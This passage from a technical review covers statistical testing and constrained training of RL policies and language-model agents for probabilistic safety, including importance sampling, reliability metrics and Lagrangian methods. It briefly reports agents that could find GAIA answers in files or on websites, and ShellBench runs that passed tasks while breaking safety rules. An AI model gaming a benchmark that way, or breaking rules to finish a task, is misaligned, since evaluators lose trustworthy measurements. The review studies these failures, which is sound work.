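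Their Beta test avoids much of this waste. It works like a bet against each candidate value *q* of the satisfaction probability, with a starting stake of 1. Before each episode, the tester predicts a pass with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2), where *s* is the number of passes in the previous *n* episodes. After the episode, the tester multiplies the stake by the probability this prediction assigned to the actual outcome, divided by the outcome's probability under *q*. If *q* is the true value, the expected stake stays at 1 and, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The tester can therefore rule out *q* once the stake reaches 1/δ, which is 50 for 98 per cent confidence.

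After *n* clean episodes the stake is 1/((n + 1)qⁿ), so we can calculate how many more episodes a policy needs if the team wants the option to stop early. For *p* = 0.85 it needs 49 clean episodes instead of 24, and for *p* = 0.999 about 13,400 instead of 3,910. Clopper–Pearson is better for a team that has a fixed number of runs and is willing to wait for all of them. The sequence is useful when many policies are clearly good or clearly bad and the team can stop early.

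Kueffner and colleagues also tested their methods on the harder problem of finding the best achievable probability in an MDP whose transition probabilities are unknown. On average, the Beta test needed 1.5 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while the only earlier method they knew to be sound needed 50 times as many.

Testing several policies creates a similar problem. Belzner and Wirsing verified the current policy after every 1,000 training episodes, which makes 60 verifications in a training run of 60,000 episodes. A team that deployed the first version to pass would give a bad policy up to 60 chances. D'Argenio and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction in such cases, which divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons. For an overall error of 2 per cent, each of the 60 verifications would need a confidence of 99.97 per cent. (Belzner and Wirsing also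 use the confidence inside training, to decide how much weight safety should get.)

### Quantiles and tail averages

Recording episodes only as pass or fail discards how bad the failures were. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) keeps this information by using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in the estimated distribution of a measured quantity, such as the damage per episode. The distribution is estimated by the share of the *k* observed episodes with a value of at most *x*, for each threshold *x*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all thresholds are within √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)) of the true shares. For 1,000 episodes and 95 per cent confidence, this margin is 4.3 percentage points.

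This method would have suited the vehicle's limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones, which Imrie and colleagues checked only on average. If 95 per cent of 1,000 trials had stayed within 20 steps, the lower bound on the true share would be 90.7 per cent. The same trials and margin of error would also cover limits of 15 or 30 steps. For a single limit chosen beforehand, marking each trial as pass or fail and using Clopper–Pearson is better because it gives a narrower interval.

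The tester can get bounds on the value at risk, which statisticians call a quantile, from the upper and lower limits of the distribution. More runs usually narrow these bounds, but not always. On the ramp, exactly 99 per cent of crossings do no damage, so the 0.99-quantile of the damage is zero. However many crossings the robot makes, they cannot rule out a slightly higher fall rate, at which the quantile jumps to 890, so the upper bound from any sound method stays at 890. Budde and colleagues point out that this is a property of quantiles, not a defect of their method.

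The conditional value at risk, or tail average, changes more smoothly but takes many runs to estimate precisely. Suppose the tail average of 89 points for the worst 10 per cent of ramp crossings comes from 1,000 crossings in which the robot fell 10 times. At 95 per cent confidence, the inequality only places the tail average between 0 and about 470. With 1,000 falls in 100,000 crossings, the range narrows to between 51 and 127. Clopper–Pearson would give 43 to 163 from the first 1,000 crossings alone, because each crossing here has only two outcomes. The inequality applies more generally, and its wider range is worth accepting when damage can take many values.

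An upper bound on average damage also requires a known maximum damage per episode. Any finite number of runs can miss a small share of episodes, and if the damage in those episodes has no limit, the average could be arbitrarily large.

### Failures too rare to wait for

Simply repeating runs becomes impractical when failures are very rare. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), a policy that controls the Go2, a four-legged robot, fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes. A tester therefore needs about 2,800 episodes to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred.

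Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the test and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose the delivery robot falls only when a gust of wind hits it, a gust occurs in one crossing in 1,000, and one gust in ten makes the robot fall. The true rate is then one fall in 10,000 crossings. The tester programs the simulator to produce a gust in half of all crossings, and in 1,000 crossings the robot falls about 50 times. Gusts are 500 times as common in the test as in use, so each fall counts as 1/500 of a fall. The estimate is 50 × (1/500)/1,000, or one in 10,000. This takes 1,000 crossings instead of hundreds of thousands.

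In general, the tester draws scenarios from a chosen distribution Q instead of the operational distribution P, and weights each failure by its probability under P divided by its probability under Q. Choosing Q is difficult. If the robot also falls when glare blinds its camera, and Q almost never produces glare, the estimate will usually be too low but will look precise. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) and the Go2 evaluation all guard against this by mixing another distribution into Q. If a tenth of the scenarios come from P itself, no failure can have a weight above 10, which also lets the tester calculate a sound bound. Testing can still miss the glare, because this safeguard only ensures that it turns up at least a tenth as often as in plain testing.

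Two of these works search for failures before estimating the failure rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, which tests language models, found that failures cluster in certain regions of the input space. It repeatedly draws inputs and shifts Q towards the ones that fail. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* fits a statistical model of where failures occur, uses it to identify a failure-prone set of starting conditions, and draws extra samples from that set.

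The failures discussed so far come from the surroundings or the input, but an agent that picks its actions at random can also fail through an unlucky series of its own choices. For language models, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the probability of such events by altering the model's weights until the rare event becomes common. The altered model serves as Q, and the correction uses the probabilities that the original and altered models give to the same output. They tested the method on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters and on more than 300 rare events, some with a probability of one in a billion, and had independent estimates of all these probabilities for comparison.

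Other methods search for failures without estimating how often they occur. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) presents one called STARLA. It looks for what Zolfagharian calls functional faults, in which an agent reaches an unsafe state, rather than reward faults, in which it collects too little reward. Safety and reward often conflict, as when a car arrives sooner by ignoring a stop sign. STARLA groups similar states, trains a model to predict which episodes will contain a fault, and uses an evolutionary algorithm to recombine episodes into ones more likely to fail. Zolfagharian compared it with random testing on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a weak car up a hill, and concluded that it exposes faults effectively with a limited amount of simulation.

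The proportion of episodes that fail in such a search measures how well the search works, not how often the robot fails in ordinary use. If a search makes the robot fall in 300 of 1,000 episodes, the robot may still fall only once in 10,000 ordinary crossings. To estimate the ordinary failure rate from the search, a tester would need the probability of each episode both in ordinary use and under the search. Importance sampling is designed so that both are known. An evolutionary algorithm chooses new episodes based on earlier ones, and testers normally do not know how probable each choice was. A search that finds no failures does not establish a low rate either, since it may have missed the episodes in which the robot falls. Developers can use the failures a search does find to repair the policy or to choose a better Q.

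### An acceptance test for bought-in policies

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods into a test for buyers who cannot look inside a policy. One example is a telecom operator that buys radio controllers from several vendors. The buyer sends states to the policy and gets actions back, but does not know how the vendor trained it or what reward the vendor used.

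An episode fails if the agent misses its goal or if its accumulated safety cost exceeds 100. Both criteria are needed because an agent that ends its episodes early has little time to break safety rules, while one that ignores the rules may complete every task. GS and colleagues calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate and accept the policy if the bound is at most 5 per cent. They apply the Bonferroni correction to achieve 90 per cent confidence over the whole grid of noise settings, typically nine.

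Twelve policies, trained with four algorithms on each of three simulated tasks, ran for 10,000 episodes each per setting. Without noise, only two passed. The table shows six of the twelve. PPO and TRPO are common learning algorithms, and the versions marked "Lag" also limit the safety cost during training.

| Task and algorithm | Missed the goal | Exceeded the cost limit | Failed in either way | Upper bound | Result |
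|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TRPO | 1.46% | 99.78% | 99.88% | 99.94% | Rejected |
| Ant, TRPO-Lag | 0.81% | 0.00% | 0.81% | 1.04% | Accepted |
| Car, PPO | 0.00% | 19.52% | 19.52% | 20.44% | Rejected |
| Car, PPO-Lag | 10.10% | 3.74% | 13.69% | 14.49% | Rejected |
| Car, TRPO-Lag | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | Rejected |
| Point, TRPO-Lag | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | Accepted |

The car policy trained with PPO reached its goal in every run, and the one trained with PPO-Lag would have passed a test of safety alone, but both clearly fail the combined test. GS and colleagues trained only one policy per algorithm and task, so these results apply only to the twelve policies, not to the algorithms.

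The test rejected the TRPO-Lag car's policy even though its observed failure rate, 4.60 per cent, was within the limit. A single test at 90 per cent confidence, which needs no Bonferroni correction, would have given an upper bound of about 4.9 per cent and accepted the policy. GS and colleagues ran the same policy twice more in the unchanged environment and measured failure rates of 4.81 and 4.59 per cent, so the policy is probably good enough and was rejected for lack of evidence. The test should err in this direction, because it is meant to limit the chance of accepting a bad policy, not the chance of rejecting a good one. With the same failure rate, roughly 15,000 episodes would have been enough to pass. The same policy did pass when Gaussian noise disturbed its actions, with failure rates of 4.44 and 4.35 per cent. The noise is unlikely to have improved its driving, and small random differences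 are enough to change the result this close to the limit.

GS and colleagues also calculate how many episodes a policy needs to pass a single test at 90 per cent confidence: 45 if none fails, 306 if 10 fail and 2,275 if 100 fail. They suggest that buyers could start with a few episodes and add more only while a pass still looks feasible. Doing this with Clopper–Pearson bounds brings back the problem of repeated checking, so buyers who do it should use a confidence sequence instead.

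Noise in the policy's observations did far more harm than noise in its actions. The TRPO-Lag car failed in 74 per cent of episodes under the weaker of the two levels of Gaussian noise tested. Bounded disturbances that were meant to be adversarial barely changed its failure rate, which suggests they were much weaker than the random noise.

The bounds on average reward are less useful. The TRPO-Lag car earned an average of 23.35 points per episode, but even after 10,000 episodes the guaranteed minimum for the average was −276.64, about 300 points lower. GS and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin grows with the range of possible returns, and their figures imply an assumed range of about 20,000 points. The same 300-point margin is tolerable for the ant, which earned an average of about 2,881 points.

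The verdicts also depend heavily on the cost limit of 100 per episode. During training, the "Lag" algorithms aimed for an average cost of no more than 25. For the TRPO-Lag ant under bounded disturbances, the upper bound on the failure rate averages 3.2 per cent across the noise settings when the limit is 100, and 79.5 per cent when it is 25. A buyer with no reason to prefer either limit cannot tell whether this policy is reliable, even by running more episodes.

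## Measuring the reliability of language-model agents

### The agent as a policy

A language-model agent combines a language model with a program, often called a scaffold, that runs the tools the model requests, such as a web browser or a database, and returns the results. The agent observes the text so far, which contains the task, its own earlier messages and the tools' results. The model uses this text to compute a probability for every possible next word fragment. The fragments it picks form actions, such as a database query or a message to a customer, so the agent is a policy. Developers first train the model to imitate text and then adjust it by reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding code that passes its tests.

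An agent can act differently on repeated runs of the same task even when it always picks the most probable next token. Rabanser and colleagues turned off random sampling in the models that allow it, and outcomes still varied. They attribute this to sources such as rounding errors that vary with server load. A small error can change one token, which can then alter everything that follows.

Nobody can write down an MDP for most tasks given to language-model agents, because it would need the probability of everything a customer might type or a web page might contain. These tasks usually also lack a formal condition φ. If an agent reaches the right result by an unsafe route, people may disagree about whether it failed. Rabanser and colleagues argue that failure, the mix of tasks and the operating conditions are all ill-defined for these agents, so the classical definition of reliability does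 not apply directly. They offer their measures as a working substitute.

Benchmarks fix the tasks and the criteria for passing them. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, an episode passes if the final database matches a prescribed one. GAIA's questions require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and only the correct short answer passes. Repeated runs can therefore estimate the probability that an agent satisfies a task's criterion, but only for that task in that simulated or partly controlled setting.

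### Twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA tasks and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the 24 in which an earlier check had found errors. They ran each task five times under identical conditions. In further runs, they paraphrased the instructions with typos and abbreviations, made tool calls fail at random, or changed the format of names, dates and tool responses. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the record of each run for broken rules.

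The ranges in the table come from the study's dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages each agent's scores over the two benchmarks.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs | 0.77–0.90 |
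| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and similar quantities | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Changed formats | The same ratio for changed formats | 0.82–1.00 |
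| Robustness | Paraphrases | The same ratio for paraphrased instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, among tasks with similar confidence | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a random success has a higher stated confidence than a random failure | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure | 0.43–0.84 |
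| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity, counting only tasks with a broken rule | 0.39–0.88 |

A task solved in 4 of 5 runs has p = 0.8 and an outcome consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A task solved in 3 of 5 runs scores 0.04. A task solved in all five runs or in none scores 1, because the measure depends only on how similar the outcomes are. The three agents at the top of Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* ranking solve only 20 to 35 per cent of the tasks, but users of such an agent can learn which tasks not to give it.

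The preprint used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so 4 successes in 5 scored the same as an even split. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan therefore reported outcome consistency of only 30 to 75 per cent. The corrected formula gives slightly too high a score if one reads it as an estimate of long-run behaviour. A task that the agent solves exactly half the time should score 0, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five runs can never split evenly and often split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0.

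The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources. Robustness is the average of its three ratios, and predictability is the Brier score alone. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, as 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations.

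### One success in *k* runs, or *k* successes

Developers often report pass@k, the probability that an agent succeeds in at least one of *k* attempts. This suits a programmer who can run an agent five times and keep the version that passes the tests. An airline whose agent handles the same request from five customers needs all five runs to succeed, so the relevant measure is pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability 0.9, pass@5 is 99.999 per cent and pass^5 is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent.

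Agents with the same average success rate of 90 per cent can differ in pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^5, the chance that all five do. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth scores 90 per cent on both measures. An agent that solves every task with probability 0.9, independently on each attempt, scores 99.999 per cent on pass@5 and 59 per cent on pass^5. The gap between the two measures therefore shows how much of the failure is due to chance variation between attempts at the same task.

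Estimating pass^k takes more runs than its formula suggests. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, the standard estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all the runs. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for simulated agent tests, gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs, for which the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2 per cent. It interprets this as the chance of serving eight users in a row well, but if the true success rate were 0.8, that chance would be 0.8⁸, or 17 per cent. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the test, but when *k* is this close to *n*, one more success raises it from 2 per cent to 20 per cent. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each data-science prompt about 100 times, which would make pass^8 far easier to estimate. Five runs often miss rare failures, since a task with a success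 rate of 98 per cent will succeed on all five runs in about nine tests out of ten.

Newer models still show the gap on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models simple questions in families of four related prompts. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single attempt and at least one correctly in every family, but on average they answered all four correctly in only 85.8 per cent of families. If errors were independent, a model with 97 per cent accuracy would answer all four correctly in about 89 per cent of families, so the models' few errors must be spread over many families. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The test did not involve an agent's tools or long chains of actions, which create more opportunities for error.

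### What improved in 24 months

Accuracy on the dashboard ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of releases brought large gains in accuracy but small ones in reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Comparing the two trends directly is somewhat unfair, since an agent that fails five tasks in six already scores 0.69 for reliability and has less room to improve. The separate dimensions of reliability are more informative.

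Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 allow a comparison between two OpenAI models released four months apart.

| τ-bench score | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Safety | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

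Predictability improved most, but this doesn't mean that GPT-5.5's stated confidence distinguishes the tasks it fails from those it completes. An agent that succeeded on 79.5 per cent of tasks and stated that same confidence after every task would score 1 − 0.795 × 0.205 = 0.84, the same as GPT-5.5. By the same calculation GPT-5.2 could have scored 0.76, and it probably scored lower because it was overconfident. Higher accuracy and better calibration are enough to explain the whole gain. Rabanser and colleagues found that on τ-bench only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could raise their accuracy even modestly by declining the tasks on which their confidence was lowest. For the other models, this was hardly better than declining tasks at random.

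The example also shows that the Brier score rises with accuracy even if an agent cannot tell its successes from its failures. Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but that claim is too strong for the Brier score, which makes up a third of the total. The flaw strengthens their conclusion, though, because it should have made reliability rise along with accuracy.

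Consistency improved less than calibration. GPT-5.5's consistency is 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, where it can work in many more ways. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more routes to a solution available. From run to run, agents repeat the same mix of actions more reliably than the same order. An auditor could predict that an agent will search, read and edit, but would be less sure which it will do first.

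Compliance has clearly improved, and the newest models break the fewest rules. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation on τ-bench. ShellBench, a benchmark released in November 2026, tests 12 models on 100 everyday office tasks, and GPT-6 Astra leads it according to Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026). But EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports 2,589 safety failures among 26,151 runs that met the correctness requirements. Of the runs that a grader checking only the result would have passed, about one in ten broke a safety rule.

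### Paraphrases and tool faults

All 15 agents coped worse with paraphrased instructions (average score 0.86) than with failing tools (0.97). Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a timeout seems a more serious obstacle than "pls" for "please". The result matters in practice because customers will not all use the tester's wording.

The comparison between faults and paraphrases is uneven because paraphrases affect every run, while far fewer runs contain a fault that the agent sees. Under the published pseudocode, one tool call in five meets a fault, but the test software then retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.1, so the agent sees a fault in only about 2 per cent of its calls. In a task with ten calls, roughly one run in five contains a visible fault, so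 an agent that gave up whenever it saw a fault would still score about 0.81. The results show that agents handle occasional faults well, but not how they would cope with a tool that stays down for an hour.

Individual scores also rest on few runs. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 1.000 for tool faults, 0.894 for changed formats and 0.872 for paraphrases. These figures match 47 successes out of 78 in normal runs, 42 with changed formats and 41 with paraphrases. The total of 78 is three runs of each of the 26 tasks, rather than the planned five, because no whole number of successes in five runs per task gives an accuracy of 60.3 per cent. Six fewer successes could easily be chance. The evidence that paraphrases do harm comes from the agreement between agents, and a difference of this size is too small for a buyer to use in choosing between two models.

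### What else the scores depend on

The reliability study used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and the scaffold can matter as much as the model. On CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce published research results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33.33 per cent with the general-purpose scaffold that the study used for GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. It scored 77.78 per cent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5*. Part of the improvement came from correcting grading errors by hand, according to *HAL*, the home page of Princeton University's agent leaderboard. A scaffold that retries, checks its work or asks for confirmation could also change consistency and safety, so the reliability scores apply to a model together with its scaffold.

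Grading errors can look like agent failures. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined a general-purpose agent that trailed a specialised one by 13 points on an airline benchmark. About half of the general-purpose agent's runs ended in a way that never triggered grading, and the leaderboard recorded them as failures. Applying the benchmark's own rule to those runs closed the gap. Such an agent would also look inconsistent, since whether a run was graded would depend on how the conversation ended. The reliability team found errors that could instead inflate scores on GAIA, where an agent could find the right answers in a file or on public websites. The team blocked these routes for the final version.

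The harm score depends on GPT-4o's judgement of severity and on an odd conversion of its scores into weights. GPT-4o's instructions describe a severity of 6 to 8 out of 10 as high and give exposed personal data as an example. The study then counts scores in that range as medium, with a weight of 0.5, and scores from 1.5 to 5.5 as low, with a weight of 0.25. This choice partly explains its finding that most violations are of low or moderate severity. An open review on PREreview points out that nobody has established how reliable GPT-4o is as a judge.

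The same review objects to equal weighting, since a bank would care more about broken rules than about varying costs. The weights can change which agent looks best. The agent with the highest overall score, 0.87, scores 0.84 on paraphrases, while GPT-5.5 ranks sixth overall but scores 0.95 on paraphrases. A buyer whose customers word their requests in many different ways might reasonably prefer GPT-5.5. Rabanser and colleagues themselves suggest dropping consistency for a brainstorming tool, because users want different ideas each time. The study includes no attackers, so a high score is not evidence that an agent can resist malicious instructions hidden in what it reads.

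### The capability objection

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measurement because current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and researchers keep moving to harder benchmarks as agents approach perfect scores on the old ones. They accept that separate measurement would be unnecessary for an agent that solved every task, since it would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence.

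Until then, agents with equal accuracy can still differ in reliability. Under the formula for outcome consistency, an agent with average accuracy *a* scores at least (2a − 1)², the value it gets if every task has the same success rate. At 80 per cent accuracy, outcome consistency can lie anywhere between 0.36 and 1, while at 99 per cent it must be at least 0.96. The objection is therefore right about consistency once accuracy is very high, but not about harm, because every run in the remaining 1 per cent could delete a database.

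Some recent evidence favours the objection even well below perfect accuracy. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents on finding the root cause of faults, with three runs per case. When a stronger model replaced a weaker one, the share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 points, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36 per cent to 7–8 per cent. The stronger model did better mostly because it solved the same cases every time. The study covers one kind of task and two models, so it does not overturn the results from 15 models on GAIA and τ-bench, but it suggests that capability can bring consistency on some tasks without anyone aiming for it.

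The accuracy an agent needs depends on its work. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues say that high-stakes work without supervision requires 99.9 to 99.999 per cent, and they doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach it. An agent that does 100 tasks a day at 99 per cent accuracy would get through only a little over one day in three without an error, about as often as the ramp robot gets through a day without a fall. At 99.9 per cent, nine days in ten would be free of errors. They acknowledge that extending the current trend in a straight line would bring perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect progress to slow, with each tenfold reduction in unreliability about as hard as the last. This is their judgement, and they have no data for it yet. A much lower accuracy can be enough where a person reviews each result before it takes effect, as with many coding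 assistants.

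## Training a policy to meet a probabilistic requirement

Test runs can show that a policy falls too often, but they do not improve it. To train a policy that meets a requirement such as P(φ) ≥ 0.99, developers have to express the requirement as a numerical objective that a learning algorithm can optimise.

### From a condition to a cost

The delivery robot's original reward counted both deliveries and falls, so the fall penalty of 890 implicitly set the acceptable fall rate. A constrained MDP separates the two by adding a cost signal and a limit *d*. The task is then to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most *d*.

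Belzner and Wirsing derive the cost from the formula. Each state that breaks the safety condition costs 1, and every other state costs 0. An episode's total cost is then its number of violations, and the episode satisfies φ exactly when the total is zero. They prefer this count to a pass or fail result because it gives the learner more detail.

Suppose the robot's designer removes the fall penalty from the reward and instead assigns a cost of 1 to a fall. The ramp now has an expected return of 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−10) = 98.9 and an expected cost of 0.01, while the corridor has a return of 90 and no cost. If the limit is one fall in 200 deliveries (*d* = 0.005), the robot can't always take the ramp, but it can take it half the time. The best policy therefore chooses between the two routes at the depot with equal probability, which gives an expected return of 94.45 and an expected cost of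 exactly 0.005. A constrained MDP may have no deterministic optimal policy, although an ordinary MDP always has one.

### Putting a price on violations

The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is to charge a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost:

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of: expected return − λ × (expected cost − *d*)

Training alternates between two updates, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The first improves the policy under the current penalty for breaking the limit. The second adjusts that penalty, which tends to rise while the policy breaks the limit and fall while the policy stays within it.

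The robot's two routes tie at λ = 890, since 98.9 − 0.01 × 890 = 90. This is the original fall penalty, which is why the routes had equal returns before. When λ is lower, the ramp is better, so the robot takes it and breaks the limit, which raises λ. When λ is higher, the robot takes the corridor and λ decreases again. A learner that responds fully to each value of λ therefore keeps switching routes. It may take each route half the time over the whole of training, but its final policy is whichever route had the higher return when training stopped.

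*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the approach as guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy with infinite data, because constrained MDPs have no duality gap, meaning that the best value under the ideal penalty weight equals the best value under the constraint. The robot example has no gap, since both values are 94.45. But at the ideal weight every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so the weight alone does not determine the policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) state the guarantee more carefully in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. For the usual alternating methods, it covers a mixture of all the policies produced during training, with one drawn at random for use. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, and any single one may break the limit badly, so in practice developers deploy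 the last policy without the guarantee.

The switching also causes violations during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated adjusting the penalty weight as a control problem. The standard update reacts only to accumulated past violations, so they added terms for the size of the present violation and its rate of change, which damp the swings. Violations can still be frequent on hard tasks. On CarButton, a simulated driving task, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports violation rates during training of about 90 per cent with the standard update, 85 per cent with the damped one and 50 per cent with its own method. A team that cannot tolerate violations while the robot learns has to train in a simulator or block unsafe actions separately.

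### Average cost and the chance of a violation

Policies with the same average cost can have different probabilities of violating the safety condition φ. Suppose one policy violates φ once per episode in 20 per cent of its episodes, and another violates it ten times per episode in 2 per cent of its episodes. If each violation has a cost of 1, both policies have an average cost of 0.2 per episode, so any limit on average cost accepts both or rejects both. But the first satisfies φ with probability 0.80 and the second with probability 0.98, so only the second meets a requirement of 0.85.

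One remedy is to give each episode a cost of 1 if it contains any violation and 0 otherwise. The average cost then equals the probability of a violation, so a limit of 1 − *p* expresses the requirement exactly. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) trains its comparison policies this way to reach their goals with probability at least 0.95. Berducci and Grosu end each episode at the first violation, so each requirement also adds a cost at most once, but discounting makes the total smaller than the true probability.

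The drawback is that the learner gets the same signal for one bad step as for forty. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone and found that this signal tends to stall learning. They went back to a cost per step, relying on the fact that the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of violations. A policy that averages at most 0.15 violations per episode therefore satisfies φ with probability at least 0.85. But a policy can also reach that probability while averaging more than 0.15 violations, so this limit would reject the policy above that satisfies φ with probability 0.98.

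Discounting weakens the implication, severely so for long episodes, and Mestres and colleagues calculate by how much. Their humanoid makes 50 decisions a second for ten seconds, or 500 in total. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the failure probability over those 500 steps could be about 30 times the intended one under their formula. An intended limit of 5 per cent would then guarantee nothing, because the resulting bound exceeds 100 per cent. They also give a tighter limit that restores the guarantee but makes the policy more cautious.

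### PSyCo and its learning algorithm

Belzner and Wirsing use the violation count and the probability for different jobs. Their method, PSyCo (Policy Synthesis under probabilistic Constraints), takes a simulator and a requirement, trains a policy, and then verifies it with the Bayesian test. The learning algorithm, SNES (Safe Neural Evolutionary Strategies), also computes the Bayesian confidence during training. It repeats five steps:

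1. Make 20 copies of the policy network and add a little random noise to the parameters of each.
2. Run one episode with each copy, and record the return, the number of violations and whether the episode satisfied φ.
3. Add the passes and failures to the totals since training began, and calculate the confidence *c* that the satisfaction probability is above the required *p*.
4. Calculate the weight on return, *w* = max(0, *c* − *c*req) / (1 − *c*req), where *c*req is the required confidence.
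5. Rescale the 20 returns and the 20 violation counts to a common scale. Then shift the original network towards the noise that went with high returns, in proportion to *w*, and away from the noise that went with many violations, in proportion to 1 − *w*.

While confidence is at or below the required level, *w* is zero and the algorithm only reduces violations. With *c*req = 0.98, a confidence of 0.99 gives *w* = 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, so return and violations count equally. The weight can change abruptly. For *p* = 0.85, a first round of 20 clean episodes gives a confidence of 0.967 and a weight of zero, and a second clean round raises the confidence to 0.9987 and the weight to 0.94.

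The violation count sets the direction of each update, and the satisfaction probability determines how much weight that direction gets. This keeps learning from stalling, as it does with a pass-or-fail cost, and avoids the mismatch between average cost and probability. However, the estimate is less reliable because the totals in step 3 combine episodes from many different policies.

### Particle Dance and Obstacle Run

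In the particle-following task, which Belzner and Wirsing call Particle Dance, the reward at each step is minus the distance to the particle, so the agent earns more by getting close to the particle it must avoid. They repeated the 60,000-episode training five times, with *p* = 0.85 and a required confidence of 0.98. The policies only just met the requirement, and those allowed one close approach earned less than those allowed four. In separate verification runs, confidence rose during training, but the algorithm could still produce policies that violated the requirement.

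In Obstacle Run, an agent crosses a five-by-five grid to a target corner while an obstacle moves at random. The agent loses one point of reward at every step. *p* was 0.9, the required confidence was again 0.98, and each of five runs lasted 20,000 episodes. The agent met the requirement easily because the quickest way to the target also leaves the least time for a collision. Particle Dance is the harder test because return and safety conflict there.

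In both tasks, episodes that violated the constraint earned more reward than episodes that satisfied it. Belzner and Wirsing consider this an efficient use of the permitted violations. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) see it as dangerous when failure is irreversible. Their simulated delivery robot must reach its target with probability at least 0.6 while using little energy. Under the standard policy, the robot sometimes abandons the delivery to save energy and otherwise takes a long, safe route.

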